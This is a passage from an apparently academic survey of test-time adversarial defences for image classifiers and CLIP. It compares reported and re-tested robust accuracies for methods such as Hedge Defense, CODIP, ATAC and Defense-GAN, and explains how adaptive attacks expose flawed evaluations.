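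The algorithm, however, raises cross-entropies instead of lowering raw scores, and with two labels these depend only on the difference m between the scores. Their sum is ln(2 + eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ), which grows as m moves away from zero in either direction. In the model, m is proportional to the distance from the classifier's boundary at 3. The defence can reach any point from −6 to 10, and the furthest from the boundary is −6, which is on the wrong side. Following the gradient from 2 also leads there. The defence corrects the error only if its random start lands to the right of 3, which has a probability of 7/16, and noise alone would do equally well. As with CODIP, a real gain over the classifier's own answer has to come from curvature or from having more than two labels.

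Real networks have both, and Hedge Defense did beat noise in the experiments. These are the results for the TRADES classifier at ε = 8/255:

| Attack on the base classifier | No defence | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 84.69% | 83.99% |
| PGD | 55.83% | 56.03% | 58.99% |
| C&W | 54.47% | 58.65% | 69.98% |
| FAB | 53.56% | 69.33% | 74.31% |
| AutoAttack | 53.09% | 54.51% | 61.28% |
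| Worst case over nine attacks | 53.06% | 53.02% | 56.21% |

C&W raises the highest wrong score relative to the true class's score. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so its examples sit just across the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can undo them. The gain depends heavily on the attack, from 3 points under PGD to more than 20 under FAB. In the last row, an image counts as a success for the defence only if all nine attacks fail on it, and the gain is about 3 points. With the defence in place, PGD also lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack does, even though AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD, which is a sign that the transferred examples were a poor test.

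Wu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. At each step it ran the whole defence, computed the classifier's gradient at the altered image, and applied that gradient to the attacker's image. This amounts to BPDA with the identity function as the substitute. On one classifier, the attack reduced accuracy with the defence only from 66.38% to 65.78%, compared with 63.17% without the defence.

Their attack ignored the random start. When Croce and colleagues re-tested the defence in 2022, they averaged each gradient over four random starts and targeted five different wrong labels in turn. They computed the attack against a five-step version of the defence, then tested the results against all 20 steps. On their 1,000 test images, the same classifier's accuracy was 59.2% both with and without Hedge Defense. On a stronger classifier, for which Wu and colleagues had reported 65.70%, accuracy was 61.0%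 with the defence and 63.0% without it. On a third, weaker classifier, it was 45.2% with the defence and 45.0% without it.

### Why the anti-adversary layer leaves the boundary where it was

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, start from the fact that an attack lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. Their layer moves the image the opposite way. Since the true label is unknown at test time, it uses the predicted label ŷ = f(x) instead, and solves

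minimise CE(f(x + γ), ŷ) over γ.

The classifier then labels x + γ. In practice the layer takes two steps from γ = 0, each changing every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction of the gradient's sign. γ has no other limit, so the two steps can move a value by up to 0.30, more than nine times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

This is targeted PGD toward ŷ, the label the classifier would have returned anyway. Each successful step raises the probability of ŷ. Once that probability is above one half, no other label can exceed it, so the classifier also labels x + γ as ŷ. The full defence therefore gives every image, clean or attacked, the same label as the base classifier. This leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so any change that fools the base classifier also fools the defence. The only exceptions come from steps that overshoot. Croce and colleagues rarely saw these exceptions, and shorter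 steps eliminated them.

Even so, the reported gains were large. On a classifier trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), another variant of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%, as one would expect of a procedure that almost never changes a label, though Alfarra and colleagues present this as an advantage.

The gain appeared because the layer hides the information that most attacks use. These attacks compare the loss at neighbouring images to find which way to move. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 90% at one image and 60% at its neighbour. The neighbour is closer to the boundary, so its loss is higher. After the layer has acted, both probabilities may be so close to 100% that the computer rounds the two losses to the same value. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack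 can then no longer use the loss to find them.

A theorem in the paper has a similar limitation, because it bounds the effort one attack, SimBA, needs to find adversarial examples but not how many exist. SimBA tries small changes along one direction at a time and keeps those that raise the loss. If the layer moves the image at least as far as SimBA does along the same direction, SimBA never succeeds. If the layer moves it less, SimBA needs more queries.

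Alfarra and colleagues recognised that adversarial examples made against the base classifier also fool the layer. The layer's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the base classifier's, but they concluded instead that it cannot be lower. That lower bound does hold, but it follows from the layer keeping the base classifier's correct labels. The two robust accuracies are therefore equal.

They defended the method by arguing that an attacker with full knowledge is the least realistic kind, since commercial services usually reveal only a model's outputs. The layer did well against attacks that rely on output scores. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% against NES, which estimates gradients from 10,000 queries. Attackers don't need these scores, however. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that relies only on the returned label, also with 10,000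 queries, and accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. The earlier paper had reported 86.0% with and without the layer against attacks of this type, which is close to the clean accuracy and suggests that those attacks had barely worked. Transferring examples from the base classifier lowered accuracy further, to 63.7% with and without the layer.

### Decision region quantification

Decision region quantification (DRQ), which Schwinn and co-workers proposed in 2022, measures how robust the decision regions near an input are. A decision region is a set of neighbouring images that all receive the same label. An attacked image may lie in a small region with the wrong label, close to a much larger region with the right one. The base classifier's output depends only on which region contains the image, but DRQ also measures how easily a small change leads out of each nearby region, so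 it uses labels other than the predicted one. DRQ compares regions by their stability, whereas CODIP uses the length of the move needed to reach them.

An adaptive attacker would look for an image near a wrong region that is itself hard to leave. Croce and colleagues did not test DRQ or include it in their index of further defences, so their results are not evidence for or against its reported gains.

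### Nine defences, each with its own attack

In their 2022 study, Croce and colleagues tested nine defences in the white-box setting, including Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer. They used CIFAR-10, mostly with 1,000 test images, and l-infinity changes of 8/255, with one exception at 2/255. No single attack suited all nine defences, so they built or chose one for each. They used the original code and weights where these were public, and wrote their own version of Hedge Defense.

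The other seven defences rely on additional networks or objectives:

- SODEF adds a layer defined by a differential equation, whose stable states should absorb small disturbances.
- Closed-loop control corrects the network's internal activations so that they stay close to a simpler surface fitted to ordinary images.
- Self-supervised purification, by Shi and co-workers, alters the image until two augmented copies of it (shifted or recoloured versions, for example) produce the same output.
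- Contrastive purification, by Mao and co-workers, alters the image so that transformed copies of it have similar internal representations, unlike those of other images.
- ATLD+ takes one gradient step toward images that a second network rates as clean.
- AID-purifier takes ten such steps with a similar network.
- Score-based purification adds noise and removes it with a generative model.

| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Base classifier | Prediction time |
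|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
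| Score-based purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The defences in the first five rows were applied to base classifiers that were already robust. None improved on its base, and four were less robust than it. The defences in the last four rows were applied to classifiers with little or no robustness. They added some, but all four remained far below what adversarial training alone achieves, and three increased prediction time more than fiftyfold.

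The evidence that none of the five defences helps is stronger than the evidence that four of them weaken their base classifiers. One percentage point is only ten of the 1,000 images, and that is the whole difference for contrastive purification. The re-test also processed images in batches of 50 instead of the original 512, which may have hurt this defence. Croce and colleagues also built a version of it that hid the comparison images from the attacker, but it did not beat the base classifier either, even under transfer attacks.

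AID-purifier looked useful on one other dataset, SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At ε = 12/255, it raised accuracy under direct attack from 10.5% to 29.1%. A longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% on the same task, so the defence had compensated for part of a weakness in the classifier.

### What went wrong in the original tests

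The most common problem was testing defences on images transferred from AutoAttack, which by default returns an image unaltered when it fails to fool the classifier. In SODEF's case, the base classifier resisted AutoAttack on about 539 of the 1,000 images, so SODEF received all of those unaltered, and its measured accuracy was 60.9%. Croce and colleagues then transferred images from APGD, the improved PGD inside AutoAttack, and kept the image with the highest loss even where the attack had not changed the base classifier's label. Some images that had only nearly fooled the base classifier did fool SODEF, and its accuracy fell to 52.2%.

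AutoAttack's default setting also weakens the attack on images where it succeeds. The attack stops once a wrong label ranks first, so many of its examples lie close to the decision boundary, and a defence that shifts each image slightly will move some of them back to the correct side by chance. Hedge Defense's accuracy was 69.2% on the default's images and 65.9% on the highest-loss images. Mao and co-workers had reported 67.79% for contrastive purification under AutoAttack but 63.83% under C&W alone. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, so if it does less damage than a single attack, the test is probably flawed.

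Self-supervised purification showed a similar warning sign. Its designers often found single-step FGSM stronger than PGD, and they measured the reported accuracy of 51.02% on FGSM examples made against the base classifier. The defence runs five gradient steps at each of eleven limits and keeps the result with the lowest loss. The usual BPDA attack would use only the gradient at the final image, but Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images so that each stage of the purification moved toward a wrong label. Their attack reduced accuracy to 3.7% after 1,000 iterations.

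The designers of closed-loop control had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the defence's corrections to zero and compute gradients through a long optimisation. The attack avoided both requirements by running the defence to obtain its corrections, treating them as constants, and taking the gradient of the final forward pass. When Croce and colleagues repeated the original type of test, they measured 34.5% accuracy, below the published 50%. With the new gradient, the same 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%.

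Adversarial examples transferred from ATLD+'s own base classifier were weaker than examples from an unrelated network. This is the opposite of what one would expect and suggests that the base classifier's gradients were misleading the attack. Because the defence makes only one differentiable step, Croce and colleagues could attack it directly, and with 100 restarts they reduced its accuracy to 12.6%.

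### How to test a defence that optimises at test time

Given these cases, Croce and colleagues recommend starting with transfer attacks that work well on the base classifier, and possibly on other public models, and using the highest-loss image when an attack fails. They also recommend comparing the defence with its base classifier under both Square, a black-box attack that uses scores, and RayS, one that uses only labels. RayS exposes defences that merely distort the scores, such as the anti-adversary layer.

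The next step is to attack the whole defence directly with APGD, using several losses and restarts. Modern software can often compute gradients through the whole procedure. If those gradients vanish or do not exist, testers should try BPDA with more than one substitute for the difficult step. For random defences, they should average over the randomness or fix the random seed. Finally, they should design an attack for the particular defence and check that it is more effective than the general ones. If it is less effective, the attack is flawed and the test has not shown that the defence is strong.

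Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider the approach promising, because test-time optimisation has helped classifiers cope with natural changes such as blur and noise, and a defence that adapts to each input has options a fixed network lacks. They ask researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. They also suggest that this computation could become an advantage if a defence forced the attacker to do even more of it than the defender. None of the nine defences showed a gain of this kind over a robust base classifier.

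### Test-time defences for CLIP

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Its image encoder E and text encoder turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings, and were trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place the embeddings of matching pairs close together. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and picking the closest, so it needs no training on the particular set of labels.

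CLIP is also very easy to attack. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) measured its average accuracy on 13 datasets at 62.57% on clean images and 0.11% under ten steps of PGD with ε = 4/255. The best of three adversarially fine-tuned versions reached only 9.87% under attack, and its clean accuracy was 37.93%. These low accuracies, and the large amount of compute that adversarial training takes at this scale, make a defence without training attractive.

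Test-time counterattack (TTC), by Xing and co-workers, is close in spirit to Hedge Defense. It uses a few steps of PGD to solve

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over δ, subject to a limit on the size of δ.

TTC aims to move the embedding away from where the attack put it, but does so only if random noise barely moves the embedding, which it treats as a sign of an attack. The objective uses no labels, and CLIP classifies the new embedding as usual. Su and Balogh object that moving away from a wrong embedding does not necessarily mean moving toward the right one.

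Their own method, ATAC, tries to find the right direction without using gradients. It makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes for each copy xᵢ

dᵢ = E(x) − E(xᵢ).

ATAC averages these differences to get d̄, then measures how well they agree by averaging the cosine of the angle between each dᵢ and d̄. The differences should point in similar directions on attacked images, because flipping and rotating partly undo an attack, and in scattered directions on clean ones. If the average cosine is above 0.85, ATAC replaces E(x) with E(x) + 7d̄ and classifies that. The plus sign may be a misprint, because the printed formula moves the embedding away from the copies, when by this reasoning it should move toward them.

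Under the same PGD attack, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy over the 13 datasets and TTC 19.74%. On clean images, ATAC averaged 60.20% and TTC 58.65%. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. ATAC was more accurate under attack than on clean images, so the attack must have been making many images easier to classify.

Su and Balogh examined this and traced it to the attack's objective. Untargeted PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the true label, so the direction of the push gives away what the true label was, and ATAC reverses it. They tested the explanation on six datasets by changing how much the attack depends on the true label:

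| Attack | ATAC's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, ε = 4/255 | 81.36% |
| Untargeted PGD, ε = 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using a label | 37.51% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong label | 35.44% |

The results support their explanation and also show that the headline figure is weak evidence of robustness. A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. Switching to a targeted attack, which requires no knowledge of ATAC, more than halves the accuracy.

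They then designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The "Avoid" attack fools plain CLIP while keeping the differences scattered, so that ATAC makes no correction. The "Lure" attack makes the differences agree, so that ATAC makes its correction, and optimises the image to be misclassified after the correction. On six datasets, ATAC's average accuracy fell from 79.7% under ordinary PGD to 24.6% under Avoid and 7.7% under Lure. (These averages are calculated from the individual results and differ slightly from those printed in the paper.) On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 86.27% to 5.83% under Lure. Corresponding attacks on TTC reduced its accuracy to 2.4% and 1.1%, although TTC ran with a smaller counterattack limit here than in the main comparison.

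Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness, and it is higher than TTC's. They also consider it an advantage that attacking ATAC takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC, but few attackers would find that a serious obstacle. The adaptive attacks used only ten steps, and a longer attack could well reduce ATAC's accuracy below 7.7%. The individual accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test on about 240 images per dataset.

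## What the reported gains of label-by-label refinement show

In 2022, Croce and colleagues attacked five defences that had been added to already robust classifiers, and found that none made its classifier more robust. CODIP is also added to a robust classifier, but its reported gains are much larger. Blau and colleagues report that CODIP raises accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 8/255 from 29.04% to 51.66% on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l2 changes of 0.5. They measured this with an attack that targeted only the base classifier.

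### The reported results

Blau and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes. They took adversarially trained classifiers from earlier work and ran AutoAttack on each under four threat models, two with l-infinity limits and two with l2 limits. The threat model used in training is called "seen", and the other three are called "unseen".

They compared CODIP with DRQ and TTE. DRQ looks for stable decision regions near the image, but is too slow for ImageNet. TTE, a simpler method from Perez, Alfarra and colleagues in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, classifies several transformed copies of an image and averages the predictions. The table gives a selection of the results. ResNet-50, WRN-70-16 and WRN-50-2 are convolutional networks, and XCiT-S is a transformer. The CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers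 rows use the pruned version of CODIP, which keeps only the most likely labels (10 for CIFAR-100 and Flowers, 20 for ImageNet).

| Base classifier and its training | Attack | Base | TTE | DRQ | CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, l2 0.5 | None | 90.83% | 90.99% | 88.79% | 87.40% |
| | l2, 0.5 (seen) | 69.24% | 71.90% | 77.56% | 78.66% |
| | l2, 1.0 | 36.21% | 41.18% | 51.28% | 59.82% |
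| | l-infinity, 8/255 | 29.04% | 36.41% | 45.37% | 51.66% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16, l-infinity 8/255 | None | 91.09% | – | 90.77% | 88.18% |
| | l-infinity, 8/255 (seen) | 65.88% | – | 71.00% | 72.02% |
| | l2, 1.0 | 27.21% | – | 39.51% | 49.21% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16, l-infinity 8/255 | None | 69.15% | – | 69.12% | 62.47% |
| | l-infinity, 8/255 (seen) | 36.90% | – | 43.96% | 46.09% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2, l2 3.0 | None | 66.91% | 66.94% | – | 63.27% |
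| | l2, 3.0 (seen) | 38.27% | – | – | 53.35% |
| | l2, 6.0 | 12.85% | 14.57% | – | 38.36% |
| Flowers, XCiT-S, l-infinity 8/255 | None | 79.30% | – | – | 78.30% |
| | l-infinity, 8/255 (seen) | 39.60% | – | – | 50.40% |

The largest gains, about 24 points on CIFAR-10 and about 26 on ImageNet, occur under l2 attacks twice as large as those used in training. Under attacks seen in training, the four CIFAR-10 classifiers gain between 6 and 9 points.

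If its reported gains are taken at face value, CODIP could replace a good deal of retraining. Two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers share a design and a training recipe, but one was trained to resist l2 changes of 0.5 and the other l-infinity changes of 8/255. Under l-infinity attacks of 8/255, the l2-trained classifier scores 47.85% and the other scores 60.77%. Adding CODIP raises the l2-trained classifier's score to 59.99%, nearly matching the classifier trained for that attack.

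In another headline comparison, Blau and colleagues report accuracy up to 52 percentage points higher than that of PAT, a form of adversarial training meant to protect against unseen attacks. PAT scored 33.30% on a ResNet-50, while CODIP scored 85.56% on a wider network trained against l2 changes. That wider network scored 78.80% without CODIP, so CODIP added about 7 of the 52 points.

CODIP's lead over DRQ is also uneven. On CIFAR-10 it reaches nearly 10 points under unseen attacks but is only 0.6 to 1.4 points under seen ones. The smaller margins are hard to interpret. In the supplement's ablations, Blau and colleagues test one of these classifiers again, apparently with the same settings, and their results differ from the main table by up to 0.6 points. They also tuned CODIP's step size and penalty for every classifier but ran DRQ with its published parameters. In the 2023 version, they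 do not say which images they used for tuning. If they used the test images, CODIP's figures are somewhat inflated.

### An attack aimed at the base classifier

For the main tables, Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and then passed the resulting images to the defence because, they write, "it is computationally impossible to attack these methods". DRQ and TTE were tested in much the same way. The figures therefore measure robustness to attacks transferred from the base classifier, even though the attacker has full access to that classifier's weights.

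The published paper refers to one appendix for a white-box attack and to another for the top-k attack of Zhang and colleagues, but its main text gives no accuracy figures from either appendix. The re-tests by Croce and colleagues do not cover TETRA, which appeared a year later.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, and it does not need to alter an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Of 10,000 test images, the WRN-70-16 mislabels 891 before any attack, and another 6,588 resist l-infinity attacks of 8/255. If Blau and colleagues used the default output, AutoAttack altered only the remaining 2,521, and about three quarters of the images that CODIP received in this "attacked" test were clean.

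CODIP labelled 7,202 of the 10,000 images correctly, 614 more than the base classifier, so it must have corrected at least 614 of the base classifier's errors. The attack failed against the base classifier on 6,588 images, and CODIP saw these unaltered. The test therefore doesn't show whether a change that fails against the classifier would succeed against CODIP. SODEF, one of the nine defences from 2022, lost almost 9 points when Croce and colleagues replaced the unaltered images with the attack's best failed attempts. A loss of that size would put CODIP below its base classifier.

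Larger attacks leave fewer images unaltered. On the l2-trained ResNet-50, l-infinity attacks of 16/255 reduce the base classifier's accuracy to 0.93%, so they alter nearly all the images it had labelled correctly. CODIP reaches 14.96% accuracy against the same attacks, and unaltered images cannot explain that score.

Those images may still be easy to correct, because AutoAttack stops once a wrong label ranks first. It counts an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary as a full success, just like one far beyond it, though CODIP may be able to correct only the first. In the earlier example of an attacked image at a bend in the classifier's margin, CODIP corrected the error with a penalty weight of 0.001, because the moves toward the true and wrong labels were 3.0 and 10.8 long. Now suppose that the attacker's limit allows another 8 units in the direction where the margin falls slowly,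 and that the attack uses them instead of stopping at the first success as AutoAttack does. The margin drops only from −0.2 to −1.0, but the move toward the true label grows to about 10.4 and the move toward the wrong label shrinks to about 7.4, so CODIP returns the wrong label.

The ablations contain direct evidence that AutoAttack's images can be unusually easy to classify by comparing distances. With the penalty weight reduced to 10, CODIP labels 34.01% of clean images correctly, but 35.29% under l2 attacks of size 0.5 and 41.65% under l2 attacks of size 1.0. True robust accuracy can neither exceed clean accuracy nor rise with the size of the attack, so at this setting the attack made some images easier for CODIP to classify. A penalty weight of 10 is impractical, and at the recommended settings accuracy does fall under attack, but a weaker form of the same effect could still be present.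 Su and Balogh found a similar effect in ATAC, where the direction of the attack revealed the true label.

Blau and colleagues present the step size α as a way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, with larger values favouring robust accuracy, and report robust accuracy gains of up to 25 points. An attack on the base classifier does not depend on α, so every setting faces the same adversarial images. An attacker who knew α would choose different images for each setting, so the best α against fixed images may not be the best against that attacker.

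### Attacks made on other models

Blau and colleagues also tested images made on other networks, without any access to the base classifier. They used an ensemble of substitute models, an l-infinity limit of 16/255 and three attacks designed to transfer well. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the usual gradient steps. Admix blends in parts of other images while it computes the gradient, and L2T learns which transformations to apply to the image as the attack proceeds. The targets were two ImageNet classifiers, apparently the same WRN-50-2 networks as in the main tables:

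| Attack | l2-trained, base | With CODIP | l-infinity-trained, base | With CODIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 87.8% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 79.7% | 80.6% | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| Admix | 74.2% | 76.4% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| L2T | 73.1% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

The gains are between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, half this limit, the same two classifiers gained 19.0 and 12.6 points.

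The contrast arises partly because the transfer attacks lowered the base classifiers' accuracy by only 8 to 16 points, which left a defence less to recover. A fairer measure is the share of the lost accuracy that CODIP recovers. For MI-FGSM on the l2-trained classifier, the attack lowered accuracy by 9.7 points and CODIP recovered 0.9, or 9%. Across the six transfer-attack cases, the share ranges from 7% to 17%. For AutoAttack with l-infinity limits of 4/255 and 8/255, it ranges from 23% to 47% on the same two classifiers. The difference therefore remains after allowing for the weakness of the transfer attacks.

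One possible explanation is the stopping rule, which leaves AutoAttack's images just beyond the boundary of the classifier whose gradients CODIP then follows. Images made on other networks have no such relation to that boundary. The evidence does not isolate this cause, because the test images also differ. The transfer tests use a smaller standard selection of ImageNet photographs, on which the l2-trained classifier is 89.4% accurate before any attack, compared with 66.91% on the full validation set. These photographs are easier to classify, so those that the classifier gets wrong after a transfer attack may be unusual. The percentages are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests about a thousand images, so the smallest gain would amount to nine images.

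A simple, direct check would be to run AutoAttack's component attacks on the same classifiers without early stopping, keep the highest-loss image in every case, and pass those images to CODIP. This would not require attacking the defence itself. If the gains shrank toward the 1 or 2 points seen above, the stopping rule and the unaltered images would explain most of the main result.

### What a full test would optimise

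CODIP returns a wrong label when some wrong label has a shorter move than the true one. With x′ = x + δ, an attack on the whole procedure should therefore solve

maximise d(x′, T(x′|y)) − min over c ≠ y of d(x′, T(x′|c)), over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first distance is the length of the move toward the true label y, and the second is the length of the shortest move toward any other label. The attack succeeds when the first distance is greater than the second, even if the base classifier labels the image correctly.

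An attacker gets the most accurate gradient by differentiating through all thirty refinement steps. Each step uses a gradient of the classifier's loss, so the attacker must compute second derivatives, which standard software can do. The resulting gradient may be erratic, because steps of constant length overshoot the minimum and turn back, and a tiny change in x′ can alter where the refinement stops. Averaging gradients over several slightly shifted starting images would make the gradient smoother.

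A tester could use a shorter version of the defence to guide the attack with less computation, as Croce and colleagues did against Hedge Defense. Cutting CODIP's thirty steps of 0.1 to six would limit each move to a total of 0.6 and change which label is chosen, but six steps of 0.5 would keep the original limit of 3.0. The tester would still have to run every resulting image through the full defence to determine whether the attack succeeded.

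BPDA can approximate the gradient with even less computation, but its substitute for the refinement can't be the identity function, which gives a gradient of exactly zero here. The attack can instead refine x′ toward y and toward a wrong label c, hold the two resulting images fixed, and compute how their distances from x′ change as x′ moves. The gradient then points toward the refined image for c and away from the one for y. The attack runs the refinement again after each step to update both images.

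This approximation overstates how much each step achieves. In the earlier linear two-label example, moving the image one unit toward a label shortens the remaining move by less than one unit, because the destination also moves. But the direction is still right, and that matters most for an iterative attack.

An attack that holds the destinations fixed would miss one way of defeating CODIP. An attacker could look for an image whose loss toward some wrong label is flat, so that the penalty would stop the run early even if the image did not resemble that class. The attacker can search for such an image by differentiating through the steps, or by adding a term to the attack's objective that directly reduces the size of the cross-entropy gradient for c.

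A full test of the pruned version would also run RPGD or the attack of Zhang and colleagues to push the true label out of the top k. It would count an image as robust only if both this attack and the distance attack failed.

### Whether the cost rules out a direct attack

Refinement adds computation to each attack step, but not a prohibitive amount. At each step, the attack needs only two of the ten CIFAR-10 refinements, the one toward the true label and the one toward the wrong label it is currently targeting, which together take 60 gradient computations. With fixed destinations, 100 attack steps on each of 1,000 test images would take 6 million gradient computations. Differentiating through the refinement might triple that to 18 million.

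By comparison, adversarial training with seven-step PGD takes about eight gradient computations per image, seven for the attack and one for the update. Two hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images therefore require about 80 million gradient computations. On this rough count, a direct attack on CODIP would take less than a quarter of the computing needed to train a base classifier of the same size. Trying several wrong labels for each image would take more computing, but a tester could begin with the two or three labels with the shortest moves.

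Before TETRA appeared, Croce and colleagues had also directly attacked slower defences. Blau and colleagues report that CODIP takes 126 to 240 times as long per prediction as its base classifier on CIFAR-10. Contrastive purification and self-supervised purification both take more than 400 times as long. Blau and colleagues cite three earlier works as precedents for attacking only the classifier, including the score-based purification of Yoon and co-workers. When Croce and colleagues attacked that method's whole procedure, its accuracy fell to less than half the reported figure.

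The objection is stronger for the unpruned method, which takes more than a thousand times as long as the base classifier on CIFAR-100 and which Blau and colleagues could not run on ImageNet. It is weak for the pruned versions, which produced the reported ImageNet results and most of the best CIFAR-100 ones. A test on a few hundred images would also be enough to detect a large error in the published figures. For the WRN-70-16 at 8/255, CODIP's accuracy should be compared with the base classifier's own 65.88%, and an image should count as a success for CODIP only if CODIP classifies it correctly under both the transferred and the direct attacks.

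## Purification with GANs and other early generative models

The purification methods of 2017 to 2021 relied on a separate model of what natural images look like, whereas CODIP, Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer follow the classifier's gradients. Training the image model requires no labels, and one model can protect any classifier that works on the same kind of image.

Four methods mark the main steps in the development of these defences. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a model that predicts an image one value at a time, and *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a GAN. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) used an energy-based model, and *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) used a score-based one. The table compares the designers' own figures with re-tests by Athalye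 and colleagues in 2018 and Croce and colleagues in 2022. All the figures are for ordinarily trained classifiers, which have almost no robustness without a defence.

| Defence | Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy | Designers' robust accuracy | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 85% | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l2 | 97% | 92–99% | 55% |
| Energy-based | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 84.12% | 54.90% | – |
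| Score-based | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 86.14% | 69.71% | 33.7% |

Neither group re-tested the energy-based method.

### Projecting an image onto a generator's range

A GAN's generator G is a network that turns a short list of random numbers z, called a code, into an image. Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, whose training solves

minimise over G, maximise over D: E[ D(x) ] − E[ D(G(z)) ],

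where x is a real image, D is the second network and E is an average. D learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones, and G learns to produce images that close the gap. After training, the set of all images G(z), called the generator's range, stands in for the set of natural images. To purify an image, Defense-GAN replaces it with the nearest image in that range.

A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose the generator's range were a flat 100-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels). Projecting an image onto the surface keeps only the part of any change that runs along it. For a random change, that part has on average 100/784 of the squared length, so about 36% of the length survives. However, an attacker can choose a change that runs entirely along the surface, and projection would leave it intact.

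Samangouei and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under ideal training, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero, so purification should leave clean images almost unaltered. They have no such result for attacked images, but hypothesise that purification removes the adversarial change.

Finding the nearest image exactly is impractical because the distance has many local minima as a function of z. Defense-GAN therefore draws R random codes and improves each one with L steps of gradient descent:

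z ← z − η ∇_z ‖G(z) − x‖²,

where η is the step size. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign, which would increase the distance.) It keeps the code z* that gives the smallest distance and passes G(z*) to the classifier.

The gradient in this formula equals 2Jᵀ(G(z) − x), where J contains the derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the code. It depends only on the generator and the image, not on the classifier or a label, so Defense-GAN needs only one search, unlike CODIP. Defense-GAN's generator takes only z as input, whereas later methods with a label-conditioned generator can search once per label.

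### Two ways for a reconstruction to go wrong

If the search fails to reproduce a clean image, the classifier receives a blurred or different object and clean accuracy falls. The search can also reproduce an attacked image too closely. The clean image x is unknown, so the objective measures the distance to the image that the defence receives, x + δ, and an exact match would preserve the attack. Defense-GAN therefore depends on its generator being able to copy digits but not adversarial changes.

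Samangouei and colleagues measured both effects by varying the number of steps L. The attack was FGSM with ε = 0.3 on a substitute network, and the defence used ten restarts. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. These figures are for a classifier trained on the original images:

| Steps L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
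|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91.41% | 79.98% | 75.95% | 39.10% |
| 100 | 95.60% | 89.11% | 81.90% | 42.21% |
| 400 | 98.08% | 93.07% | 85.57% | 47.54% |
| 800 | 99.38% | 92.16% | 88.32% | 46.44% |
| 1,600 | 99.67% | 90.08% | 91.25% | 49.52% |

On MNIST, going from 400 to 1,600 steps raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 3.0 points. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer search, which starts to retain parts of the adversarial noise. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack is still rising unevenly at 1,600 steps, perhaps because the generator's output is still far from a faithful copy of the input.

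The number of restarts matters even more. With 100 steps and a single random code, the classifier labelled only 64.36% of clean MNIST digits correctly, since many searches ended at a poor reconstruction. This rose to 95.60% with ten codes and 97.53% with twenty. Accuracy under attack rose from 50.11% with one code to 89.11% with ten and 93.10% with twenty. The restarts can run in parallel, but each search must take its steps in sequence, so the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, L. Fifty steps from ten codes took 0.17 seconds per image on one GPU.

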